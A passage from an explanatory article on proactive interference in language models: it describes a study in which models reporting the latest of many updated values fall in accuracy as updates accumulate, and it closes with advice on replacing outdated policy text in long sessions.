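A large amount of early text can also outweigh the most recent version, even when the model should follow the most recent one. Psychologists call this proactive interference, in which older memories disrupt the recall of newer ones. For example, if a patient's blood pressure is 120 on arrival, 128 ten minutes later and 125 on leaving, someone asked for the latest reading may give an earlier one by mistake.

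Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested language models on a longer version of this task. The models read a stream of updates to 46 items, such as "visual art" or "tools", then had to report the last value of each. As the number of updates per item rose from 3 to 400, accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of that number, to near zero for many models. The wrong answers were at first mostly values from just before the final one, but as updates increased, the models reported much older values and eventually ones that had never appeared.

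More updates also make the text longer, so Wang and Sun ran a control that kept the stream fixed and changed only how many of the 46 items the model had to report. Accuracy fell in much the same way as that number rose. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect with two items but scored below 5% with all 46, so length can't be the whole explanation. However, the control doesn't change the number of outdated values per item. Replacing some of those values with unrelated text of equal length would be a more direct test.

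Larger models resisted interference better, but context window size made no significant difference. Telling the models to forget the earlier values or focus on the latest ones helped only slightly.

These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Laddha and colleagues, where the later of two instructions usually won, because the amount of competing text is very different. Their later instruction competed with only one earlier instruction, whereas the final value in Wang and Sun's test may compete with 399 others. Reporting 46 values is also harder than obeying one instruction. In the conversations of Canaverde and colleagues, where compliance recovered after each new constraint, only a few old constraints were competing with the new one.

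Interference also differs from override by examples. A hundred replies that name the airport desk all support the same alternative, so their evidence adds up. Outdated values that disagree with each other make the current one harder to pick out, but they don't favor any particular replacement. An experimenter can distinguish the two effects by recording which errors the model makes. If an assistant has seen many versions of a refund policy, applying various old ones suggests interference, while repeating the same mistake makes override more likely.

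An airline that changes its refund policy during a long session should therefore replace the old text instead of adding another update below it. The outdated policy is then gone from the context, but the replies that followed it remain and can still lead the model to act as it did before, as in the goal reversal test.
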